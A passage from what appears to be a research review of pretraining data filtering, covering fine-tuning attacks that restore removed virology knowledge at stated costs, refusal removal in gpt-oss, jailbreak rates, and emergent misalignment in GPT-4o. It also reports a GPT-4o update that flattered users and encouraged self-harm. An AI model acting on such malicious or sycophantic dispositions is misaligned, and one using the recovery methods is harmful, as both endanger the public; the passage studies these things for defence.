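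Larger models take more computing to restore, partly because each step takes more and partly because they need more data. The researchers had expected larger models to need less data because they learn faster. They did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, which mattered more. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models recover after a smaller share of their pretraining, but they also gave those models more pretraining text, whereas the protein models all had the same amount.

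The researchers think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than their largest would cost between $4,700 and $7,900. That would deter some people but still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

These figures leave out the cost of finding suitable sequences. The researchers consider that reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public. Protein models therefore mostly lack the protection that scarce data might give a filtered language model. They suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. The results give some support for data controls, because models didn't learn to predict a removed family of viruses well just by training on other families.

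The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also stopped training earlier than the original ESM-2 developers did. The effect of filtering was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have increased it.

Attacks that need less compute than full fine-tuning might also exist. Some protein models look up related sequences while they work, and the researchers expect filtering could be less effective for these models. The tests measure how well models predict viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how those scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

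### Recovering what Evo 2 never saw

Fine-tuning can also put back knowledge missing from Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on some of the missing viruses and tested it on close relatives they had held back. After 0.72 hours of fine-tuning on one chip, the model predicted the held-back genomes about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data.

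The model could therefore fill in some gaps by itself once it had seen similar viruses, but it did much worse with more distant relatives. In one case, its average perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In another case, fine-tuning for much longer made no significant difference. Removing whole groups of related viruses will therefore give more protection than removing individual species, at least until an attacker finds data on the missing group.

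Evo 2's ability to predict the effects of mutations took longer to recover. Its score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 hours on one chip, which would cost about $116 at the price used in the protein study. This brought it close to an unfiltered ESM-2 model. However, ESM-2 was trained on proteins and Evo 2 on genomes, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of this ability the filter had removed. The October 2026 study avoids this problem by comparing models that differ only in their training data.

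Wei and colleagues also got useful predictions from Evo 2 without changing it, by training a probe (a simple statistical model that takes another model's internal signals as input) to predict the effects of viral mutations. The probe worked about as well with signals from Evo 2 as with those from the unfiltered protein model. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson conclude that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone".

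This may overstate the result, because the probe learned from measurements of viral mutations, which supplied some of the missing information. The rest probably came from patterns that viral and other genomes share. Wherever the information came from, a developer faces the same practical problem, because Evo 2's poor score before fine-tuning had suggested that it contained very little information about these viruses.

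Even with these methods, Evo 2's mutation scores reached only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. They also tested how well the model predicts the severity of the disease a virus causes, but had data for only one kind of virus. For now, an attacker who undoes the filter gets an unreliable tool, mainly because current genome models are not very good at these tasks. A better model with the same filter could be much more dangerous once the filter is undone.

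## What a model loses by never seeing harmful text, and methods that keep the text

Even if nobody puts the removed knowledge back, a model that has never read harmful text may be worse at recognising it, and so worse at refusing to produce it. Most of the evidence concerns toxic language (insults, obscenities and threats), and may not apply to technical subjects such as virology. Researchers have developed methods that keep harmful text in the training data but control when the model uses it, or where in the model the knowledge is stored.

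### Removing toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. For some models, they used an automatic tool to rate each document's toxicity and removed those above a threshold. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying it. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before this test, but that did not make up for what the filter had removed.

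Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on most question-answering tests, including those that had nothing to do with toxicity.

| Text removed | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|
| Most toxic 2% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic 5% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 14% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 39% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic 8% | +1.7% |

Losing data may explain part of the decline, but it can't explain why removing the least toxic 8% helped. Another likely reason for the decline is that toxic documents are often valuable in other ways. In one of the two datasets, books were the most toxic source and also the most readable.

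These models had no post-training to discourage toxic language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether such training changes the results. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, which made up as much as 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the signals away from it as the model writes.

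The table compares the model trained without 4chan text and the one trained with 10%. Toxicity ranges from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 2.60 | 50 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32 | 2.62 | 29 | 2.62 |
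| Training on preferred answers | 39 | 2.71 | 27 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 2.63 | 16 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 2.88 | 3 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before correction, but less toxic after any one of these corrections. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the other model, and worsened its predictions much less. Steering helped most when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and helped less above that share.

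Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has independent directions in its internal signals, so some concepts share directions. A rare concept tends to overlap more with others, so suppressing it disturbs them too. Training on more toxic text makes the model represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing other concepts. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the researchers added examples of it.

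They also tested resistance to an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of requests for the model trained without 4chan text and 38.5% for the model trained with it, a difference of 15 requests that could be chance. If the model trained with 4chan text were released with open weights, anyone who downloaded it could leave the steering off, and without steering it is the more toxic of the two.

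### Does ignorance weaken refusals?

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied a wider range of harmful text, including material on hacking, fraud and violence. They rated text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave every model the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

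After all this training, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, this test measures how well refusals survive further training, rather than how well the model first learned them. Keeping only text rated 0 is also a much broader filter than removing one technical subject.

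Rathi and Radford found something different when they taught their medical models to refuse. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse everyday health questions and answer other requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both. The results depended on the kind of filtering:

- The model trained with token replacement, which never saw the medical words at all, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. It showed no notable increase in refusals of other requests.
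- The model trained with loss masking, which read the medical words but did not learn to produce them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- The model trained with document filtering refused other requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned the distinction.

Filtering improved refusals in one case out of three. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can learn to refuse by making an easy distinction between familiar and unfamiliar words. This would explain why replacement worked best, since it makes medical words as unfamiliar as possible. A document filter leaves many medical words in the remaining text, so they are a less reliable signal of when to refuse.

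Most insults consist of ordinary words, so a model often can't recognize toxic language from vocabulary alone. "Go back to where you came from" is harmless advice when said to a lost hiker and abuse when shouted at an immigrant. A model has to learn the difference from examples, and a toxicity filter removes many of them.

The two kinds of text also differ in what happens when a refusal fails. A model that doesn't recognise an insult can still write one, because it knows the words. A model that fails to refuse a question about a removed technical subject is likely to give a wrong or useless answer. But if the user pastes a relevant document into the prompt, the model can answer without having learned the subject, so refusals matter more.

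Relying on unfamiliarity has a drawback for dual-use subjects. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the filtered models' internal signals distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would struggle to refuse some and answer others. This is a problem for a developer who wants a model to help with vaccines but not weapons.

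### Why deception is hard to filter out

Some proposals would filter out text that might give a model bad dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, an online proposal, suggests having a language model score each passage for traits such as deceptiveness, then deleting the worst passages and rewriting the milder ones. It estimates that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. When the proposal appeared, nobody had tested the idea by training a model this way. The proposal acknowledges that a model trained without deceptive text might be worse at detecting deception, much as Longpre and colleagues' models became worse at identifying toxic text.

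Some researchers have also proposed removing writing about how developers test and monitor models, so that a model would know less about how to evade oversight.

A filter can only remove a disposition if the disposition comes from documents the filter can identify. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour, suggests that it often doesn't. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuning examples contained nothing about power or about AI's relationship with people, so a filter for either topic would have passed them all.

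In a comparison set of training examples, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model trained on this set did not become broadly misaligned, even though the code was the same as in the other set. The difference seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A filter that judges whether the code is dangerous would treat both sets alike.

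Tice and colleagues (2026) studied a source that is easier to identify, text about AI itself. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect remained after post-training. This suggests that developers can influence a model's dispositions through pretraining data, but the large improvement came from adding text, not deleting it.

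Deleting every text that could teach a model about deception would be much harder than deleting stories about rogue AI. A model can learn how people deceive each other from spy novels, fraud trials, histories of wartime intelligence, advice on bluffing at poker and warnings about scams. Even if a developer removed all of these, a model that understands that people can hold false beliefs and act on them might work out that creating a false belief can be useful. Filtering can make deception less familiar to a model, but it can't ensure that the model has no tendency to deceive.

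### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues' main proposal was to rewrite harmful text and add new lessons based on it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Two classifiers rate each text from 0 to 5, and the researchers use the higher rating so that they miss less harmful material.
2. A language model rewrites text rated 1 to 3 as, for example, a podcast or classroom lesson that puts the subject in context. In one case, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
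3. For text rated 4 or 5, a language model writes conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. It also turns these conversations into articles about the ethical issues.
4. The training program inserts a special marker at random places in unsafe text, so that the model associates the marker with such text.

Developers can use the marker while the model is answering. A program considers several possible continuations, discards the half that the marker is most likely to follow, and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

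The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics. Each row from the third on adds something to the one before.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| Ethical articles added | 20.0% |
| Markers added | about 8% |

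When Maini and colleagues used markers only in fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of requests, so adding them during pretraining seems to matter. The researchers report little effect on general test scores.

These results make a good case for rewriting when the aim is to keep a model from being abusive or helping with crimes that need little expertise. They are less relevant to weapons knowledge, because rewriting deliberately preserves factual information. A virology protocol is no less useful to an attacker when it is rewritten as a classroom lesson with a warning. A developer could have the language model leave out the dangerous details, but that would be filtering them out and putting other text in their place.

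Rewriting also doesn't solve the problem of missed documents. If the classifiers rate a harmful document 0, the model reads the original version, without a marker. Rating a harmless document too highly does less damage than it would with a filter, because the model still sees a version of the document.

### Teaching the answer and the refusal together

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) introduced Token Inoculation, a method that uses a marker to teach a model dangerous knowledge while keeping that knowledge out of ordinary answers. The method starts with a model that has already had post-training.

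First, the researchers continue pretraining on biology papers related to weapons, mixed with general text. A program scores how close each sentence is to language about manipulating organisms, as opposed to treating patients, and puts a marker before the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't train the model to produce the marker. Next, they fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse when there is no marker. The developer never inserts the marker when serving the public, so the model should refuse by default.

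The label changes only what the model reads before the sentence or answer, and all the text can still update all of the model's parameters. The method therefore controls when the model uses its knowledge, but not where the model stores that knowledge.

The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter model to compare this method with ordinary refusal training and with RMU, the unlearning method introduced with WMDP. The middle column covers hazardous biology, and the last covers general biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

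| Method | Correct on WMDP biology | Correct on other exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning | 22.9% | 72.7% |

A score below 25% is possible because refusals count as wrong answers. Refusal training alone was the most effective at blocking hazardous questions, but the model also refused many harmless ones. Token Inoculation had a better balance. When the models had to write out their answers, the one trained with Token Inoculation refused 88% of the hazardous questions but also 30% of ordinary virology questions. The model with only refusal training refused 48% of the ordinary ones.

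The researchers also varied how many of the hazardous answers used in fine-tuning were correct, from 30% to 100%. The models that ended up with more hazardous knowledge were generally better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. This complicates Rathi and Radford's encouraging result, because even if ignorance of a subject helps a model refuse all questions about it, knowledge seems to help the model tell which of those questions are dangerous.

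The models answered more hazardous questions when the researchers marked too few sentences, and did worse on ordinary virology when the researchers marked too many. The scoring program relies on keywords, so it could also miss dangerous sentences with unusual wording.

The method depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When users typed the marker into a question, the model refused slightly more often. But someone with the model's parameters could put the marker directly before the answer, where the model has learned to respond to it, or fine-tune away the refusals. The researchers leave such attackers out of the study's scope and did not compare the method with data filtering. For an open-weight model, the method would be much worse than filtering, because it trains the model to produce the answers an attacker wants.

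### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Two other methods aim for a result closer to that of filtering. They train the model on harmful text but direct what it learns from that text into a particular set of parameters. The developer can then delete only those parameters.

In its simplest form, the change that training makes to a parameter after each batch of text is:

new value = old value − *s* × *m* × *g*

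Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if the parameter increased slightly, and *s* sets the size of the step. In normal training, *m* is always 1. To prevent a text from changing a parameter, the training program sets *m* to 0 for that parameter. The model can still use the parameter to make its prediction.

Selective Gradient Masking, the version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), sets aside a small part of each layer of the model for the unwanted subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) instead adds a separate group of parameters, or module, for each of several subjects. Roland and colleagues developed GRAM in the 2026 study that also produced the filtering results for models of up to 5 billion parameters.

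In both methods, a text's label determines which parameters the model uses to predict the text and which ones are updated in training on it. The GRAM figures are for the 800-million-parameter model in the study's main experiment.

| Method and label | Parameters that help predict the text | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking: unwanted subject | All | Only the removable ones |
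| Masking: harmless | Only the general ones | Only the general ones |
| Masking: no label | All | All |
| GRAM: one of the special subjects | The general ones and that subject's module | The module always, the general ones half the time |
| GRAM: general text | The general ones, plus a random module a fifth of the time | All those in use |
| GRAM: no label | All | All |

Training the model on harmless text with the removable parameters switched off prepares it to work after the developer deletes them. GRAM leaves its modules out for most general text, but sometimes includes one so that the model also works well with a module switched on.

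In the full study of GRAM, developers can adjust how often text on a special subject updates the model's general parameters. More frequent updates make the model better at the subject, but also leave more of the knowledge behind when the developer deletes the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general parameters as frozen whenever the model learns from a special subject.

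### Why missed documents do less damage

Selective Gradient Masking puts documents whose subject is unclear in the unlabelled group, which can update every parameter. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, most of the harmful knowledge in these documents still ended up in the removable parameters, rather than spreading as widely as knowledge from documents that a filter misses.

They found a likely reason by measuring which parameters changed most in response to different texts. Once the labelled examples had taught the removable parameters about the unwanted subject, new text on that subject changed those parameters most, even without a label. Because of this effect, called absorption, what the model learns from unlabelled documents on the subject also tends to be stored in the removable parameters.

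To measure how much knowledge leaks into the general parameters, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. By this measure, a filter's leakage is 100%, because the model trains normally on all the text the filter misses.

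The leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If 1% leakage held for the filter in the earlier worked example, the model would learn about as much from the 6 million missed tokens as from 60,000 tokens. This comparison is optimistic because Spanish is much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous biology is from harmless biology. The researchers also chose the unlabelled text at random, whereas a real classifier might miss the same topic every time. The model might then have too few labelled examples of that topic for absorption to work.

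A second experiment used more realistic labels. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier for the labels. Biology facts also appear in articles on other subjects, so some unwanted text had the wrong label. They compared masking to two filters, a narrow one that removed only biology articles and a wide one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

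Masking made the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. The masked model predicted neighbouring subjects better than the model trained with the wide filter, but worse than the one trained with the narrow filter. Masking also made training on general subjects 5% or 6% less efficient. The loss of efficiency was greater in the Spanish experiment, where the masked model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

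The removal was as durable as filtering. The table shows how much biology text the researchers needed to fine-tune each model back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Biology text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Narrow filter | 85 million tokens |
| Wide filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million tokens |

The researchers used tiny models and measured only how well these models predicted text. They expect a masked model to be as vulnerable as a filtered one when someone supplies dangerous information in the prompt.

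### One model with sixteen configurations

GRAM also lets a developer give different users different knowledge. Roland and colleagues used one module for each of the four special subjects in their corpus, such as virology and cybersecurity. Each module can be on or off, so one model has 16 configurations. With filtering, a developer would have to train 16 models to get the same choice. GRAM would therefore make it much cheaper to offer one version to registered specialists and another to everyone else.

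The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories, using a model with 26 million parameters and modules for four of the 48 story topics. They again report compute ratios, where an ordinary model trained on all the text scores 1. With the module for alien encounters switched on, GRAM scored 0.99 on those stories, the same as a filtered model whose training data included them. On stories about deadlines, a forgotten topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. GRAM was slightly worse than the filtered model on the other 44 topics, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.96.

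They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on their main corpus and compared five of its configurations with five filtered models, one trained on none of the special subjects and four trained on one each. GRAM closely matched the filtered models on both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed, using a fifth of the total training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as the filtered models did. That is a limited attack, and the researchers expect more text or computing to restore some of the removed knowledge, as it does in filtered models.

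With all four modules switched on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on at once. This matters because a biosecurity laboratory might need a model with knowledge of both virology and cybersecurity.

Roland and colleagues found that GRAM's results tracked those of filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, including the gap on removed subjects, which widened with model size. Larger models were still better than smaller ones at those subjects in absolute terms. GRAM's virology result at the largest size was unexpectedly good, which the researchers attribute to its training settings.

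GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when half of the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, GRAM reached a compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the filter. This is a substantial improvement, but GRAM still leaves the model with much of what an ordinary model learns about those subjects. As with masking, the researchers removed labels at random, and they don't yet know how well GRAM works when the classifier makes systematic mistakes.

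A simpler method did just as well when all the labels were correct. The researchers trained one filtered model, then added a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, for each special subject and trained only the adapter on the missing text. A developer can also switch subjects on and off with this method, but the model got worse when several were on at once. With half the labels missing, the method did no better than filtering, because the filtered model had already learned from the unlabelled text. A developer with good labels who needs only one special subject at a time might still prefer it, because it requires fewer changes to pretraining.

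A developer could also delete GRAM's modules before publishing an open-weight model. Users would receive something close to a filtered model, equally vulnerable to fine-tuning and supplied documents. Until the modules are deleted, the full model contains all the dangerous knowledge, so someone who stole it would not need to restore anything. A developer who trains only a filtered model doesn't face that risk.

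Like filtering, both methods may fail on knowledge that is thoroughly entangled with ordinary science, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives post-training. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

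## Where developers and governments rely on filtering

Ordinary data filtering is already common at AI companies, unlike methods that confine knowledge to removable parameters. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work. But companies filter for several safety reasons, and much of what they remove is unrelated to weapons.

### What developers remove

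Some filters protect privacy by removing pages full of home addresses and phone numbers. Others remove pornography, spam or illegal material. OpenAI (2025) describes excluding sites that collect personal data, along with sites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material. A list of excluded websites would let through a virology paper in a respectable journal, so a developer who wants to catch that paper needs a filter that targets dangerous capabilities.

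OpenAI built a training-data filter for GPT-4o, a closed model, and reused it for its open-weight model gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The company claims little more than that the filter makes the model safer. It justified the release mainly with tests in which its own researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could.

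The start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as one of two parts of its safety work. But the company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and left filters for individual harms to future training. A reader who saw only the summary could easily think that weapons-related papers had been removed too.

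The cards for the newest closed models are vaguer about filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering in its section on training data, but its only example is reducing personal information. Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification" for Claude Fable 5. It used the same words for Claude Opus 4, and they do not confirm the reported filtering of that model's training data.

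*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, includes a wider survey of one 2025 model from each of the ten organisations whose open-weight models people downloaded most. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting data for safety. Google wrote one to three sentences about it for Gemma 3, as did Alibaba for Qwen3, and DeepSeek didn't mention it for R1. Some of the six were describing later safety training, so fewer than six may have filtered pretraining data for safety, though a developer may also filter without reporting it.

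Developers of biological models are much more specific about what they filter. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data, and the Evo 2 team did the same with viral genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls filtering the "safeguard of choice" for such models. These models don't hold conversations, so their developers can't train them to refuse a request in words.

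| Model | Parameters public? | What the developer reports removing | Aimed at dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Yes | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | Yes |
| Beam | Yes | Duplicates, personal data, sexual content | Not yet |
| Evo 2 | Yes | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Yes |
| ESM3-open | Yes | Many viral proteins | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Personal information, illegal content, and text that fails unspecified safety filters | Unclear |
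| Claude Fable 5 | No | Duplicates, and whatever the "classification" was for | Unclear |

### Closed and open-weight models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It can't do the same with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

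Closed models also have other protections. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers alongside it, and can make it refuse more kinds of requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. Few of these protections still work once a developer releases a model's parameters. When Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but someone with enough computing power could train Beam in the same way.

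A filter can matter much more for an open-weight model, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model receives a million dangerous requests. It fails to refuse 5% of them, a classifier misses 2% of the resulting answers, and a data filter makes half of the remaining answers useless. If these failures are independent, the number of useful answers is as follows.

| Situation | Without a data filter | With a data filter |
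|---|---|---|
| Closed model with refusals and a classifier | 1,000 | 500 |
| Open-weight model after attackers remove both | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The filter halves the number of useful answers from both models, but it prevents 1,000 times as many from the open-weight model. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because people who can remove refusals can probably also fine-tune the missing knowledge back in or supply it in a prompt. Filtering is therefore most needed in open-weight models, but attackers can also get around it most easily there.

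The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls training data selection one of the strongest defences for open-weight models, but recommends combining it with other defences, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content produces which capabilities.

Filtering training data matters less for a closed model. Its developer has to screen prompts and answers anyway, in case a user pastes in a dangerous paper, and a good screen will also catch dangerous answers that draw on the training data. Filtering then helps mainly if a jailbreak defeats the screen or someone steals the model's parameters. Anthropic doubted that this protection was worth making its models worse at biology.

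Anthropic avoids that drawback with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same parameters. Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Anthropic initially offered Mythos only to vetted partners. But the model behind Fable still has the dangerous knowledge, so preventing misuse depends on the safeguards and on keeping the parameters secure.

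### What European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The official form covers the data's size and sources, copyright, and the removal of illegal content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the form's highest range. Under illegal content, it lists measures that may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal ones. It doesn't give figures for how much any of these measures removed.

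The form has no question about dangerous capability. Most papers on viral vectors or reverse genetics are legal, so a developer could keep all of them and still answer the question about illegal content truthfully. The form has an optional box for other information about data processing, where OpenAI entered "N/A". Elsewhere, OpenAI states that it filtered the data for "quality and safety" but doesn't explain what it counted as unsafe.

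The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering training data as one example of a measure developers might take, but they can choose others instead. This flexibility makes sense because a filter that suits an open-weight protein model may be a poor choice for a closed chatbot. But outsiders can't tell from a company's signature whether it filters out weapons-related material, or how well.

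### Restricting data at its source

A filter affects only the model whose developer uses it. If nine developers remove a dataset and a tenth does not, an attacker can use the tenth developer's model. Companies have little reason to filter when similar models already offer the same knowledge. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning it wouldn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. OpenAI was likewise reassured to find that existing open models came close, on most biology tests, to the version of gpt-oss it had deliberately made dangerous. If every developer compares its model with the others in this way, overall risk can keep rising even if no single release seems to raise it much.

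Restricting access to the most dangerous data would affect every developer who relies on public sources. In February 2026, researchers called for restricting the most dangerous biological data through tiered access. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part that could do most to help someone build a weapon. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Pannu, who argues that because people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, it is worth guarding against the worst outcomes without knowing when they might become possible.

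Tiered access could also make it harder to restore removed knowledge through fine-tuning or an AI agent's searches. This matters particularly for biological models, because attackers can use public sequences to restore that knowledge cheaply.

Restrictions work best on data that nobody has published yet. Once a dataset is online, people keep copies, so removing the original mostly inconveniences those who follow the rules. New measurements of how mutations change a virus are better candidates for restriction, because someone without access would have to repeat the experiments. A tiered access scheme would need a fast way to grant honest laboratories access during an outbreak. It wouldn't stop a model from inferring the missing results from open data, or a government from running its own experiments.

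### What a credible claim would disclose

A developer that claims to have made a model safer by filtering should publish four things:

- **The share of data removed**, ideally broken down by subject.
- **An estimate of recall**, with an explanation of how the developer arrived at it.
- **A comparison with an unfiltered twin**, a model that differs only in its training data.
- **The cost of recovery**, including the text, computing and expertise needed to restore the missing knowledge.

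Recall is the hardest to estimate. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen documents that passed the filter and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passed documents are harmful. In a corpus of a billion documents, nearly a million harmful ones could still remain. The filter in the earlier example missed 5,000 harmful documents among the roughly 990 million that passed, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 on average to find one.

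Developers can test a filter with less effort by mixing known harmful documents into the corpus and counting how many it catches. If it catches 950 out of 1,000, its recall is about 95% for documents of that kind. But this test can't reveal a dangerous topic that the developer didn't think to include.

The table compares what OpenAI published about gpt-oss with filters from four research projects: the weapons filter Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic, Rathi and Radford's medical filter, O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, and the virus filters in the protein-model study.

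| Claim | Share removed | Recall | Unfiltered twin | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Only that several biology datasets were roughly halved | No | Only a rough comparison, with o4-mini | No |
| Anthropic's weapons filter | No | A combined accuracy score on synthetic documents | Yes | No |
| Medical filter | Yes | A combined accuracy score | Yes | Yes, in text needed |
| Biology filter | Yes | 98% for the blocklist, on test documents | Yes | A minimum, in training steps |
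| Virus filters | Yes | Nearly complete, using database labels | Yes | Yes, in dollars |

Three of the five, all research projects, cover all four points in some form. Of the five, gpt-oss is the only model that a company released for general use, and OpenAI published little about its filter. OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made dangerous. Those tests are arguably more useful for deciding whether to release the model, but they don't show how much the filter contributed. The Evo 2 team clearly described what it removed but did not release an unfiltered model that outsiders could use for comparison.

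Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, thinks companies hide the details of pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims (Goldman 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said of filtering at the big companies. These reasons justify keeping the dataset secret, but a company could publish the percentage of data it filtered out or an estimate of its filter's recall without revealing which books it used. It would have a better reason to withhold the list of topics its filter handles badly, since an attacker could use that list.

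In principle, a company could also prove that it left certain data out without revealing the data it used. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for this, but they need far too much computing power for a training run with trillions of tokens. Outside auditors with access to the data are a more realistic option for now.

### The same tools in the hands of censors

The methods that filter virology out of training data can also filter out accounts of a massacre in a country's history. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make AI models safer are unintentionally building tools for censorship. They cite reports that Chinese companies filter politically "problematic" material out of their training data and keep lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's official newspaper has also been building a "mainstream values corpus" of text that the party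 considers safe for training.

Censoring text at its source can affect companies that never agreed to it. Ball and Hackemann point to studies in which Western models gave censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script had already passed through Chinese government controls. This is evidence that restricting data at its source affects all developers, as supporters of tiered access to biological data hope. It also shows why decisions about what goes into the restricted tiers would need close supervision.

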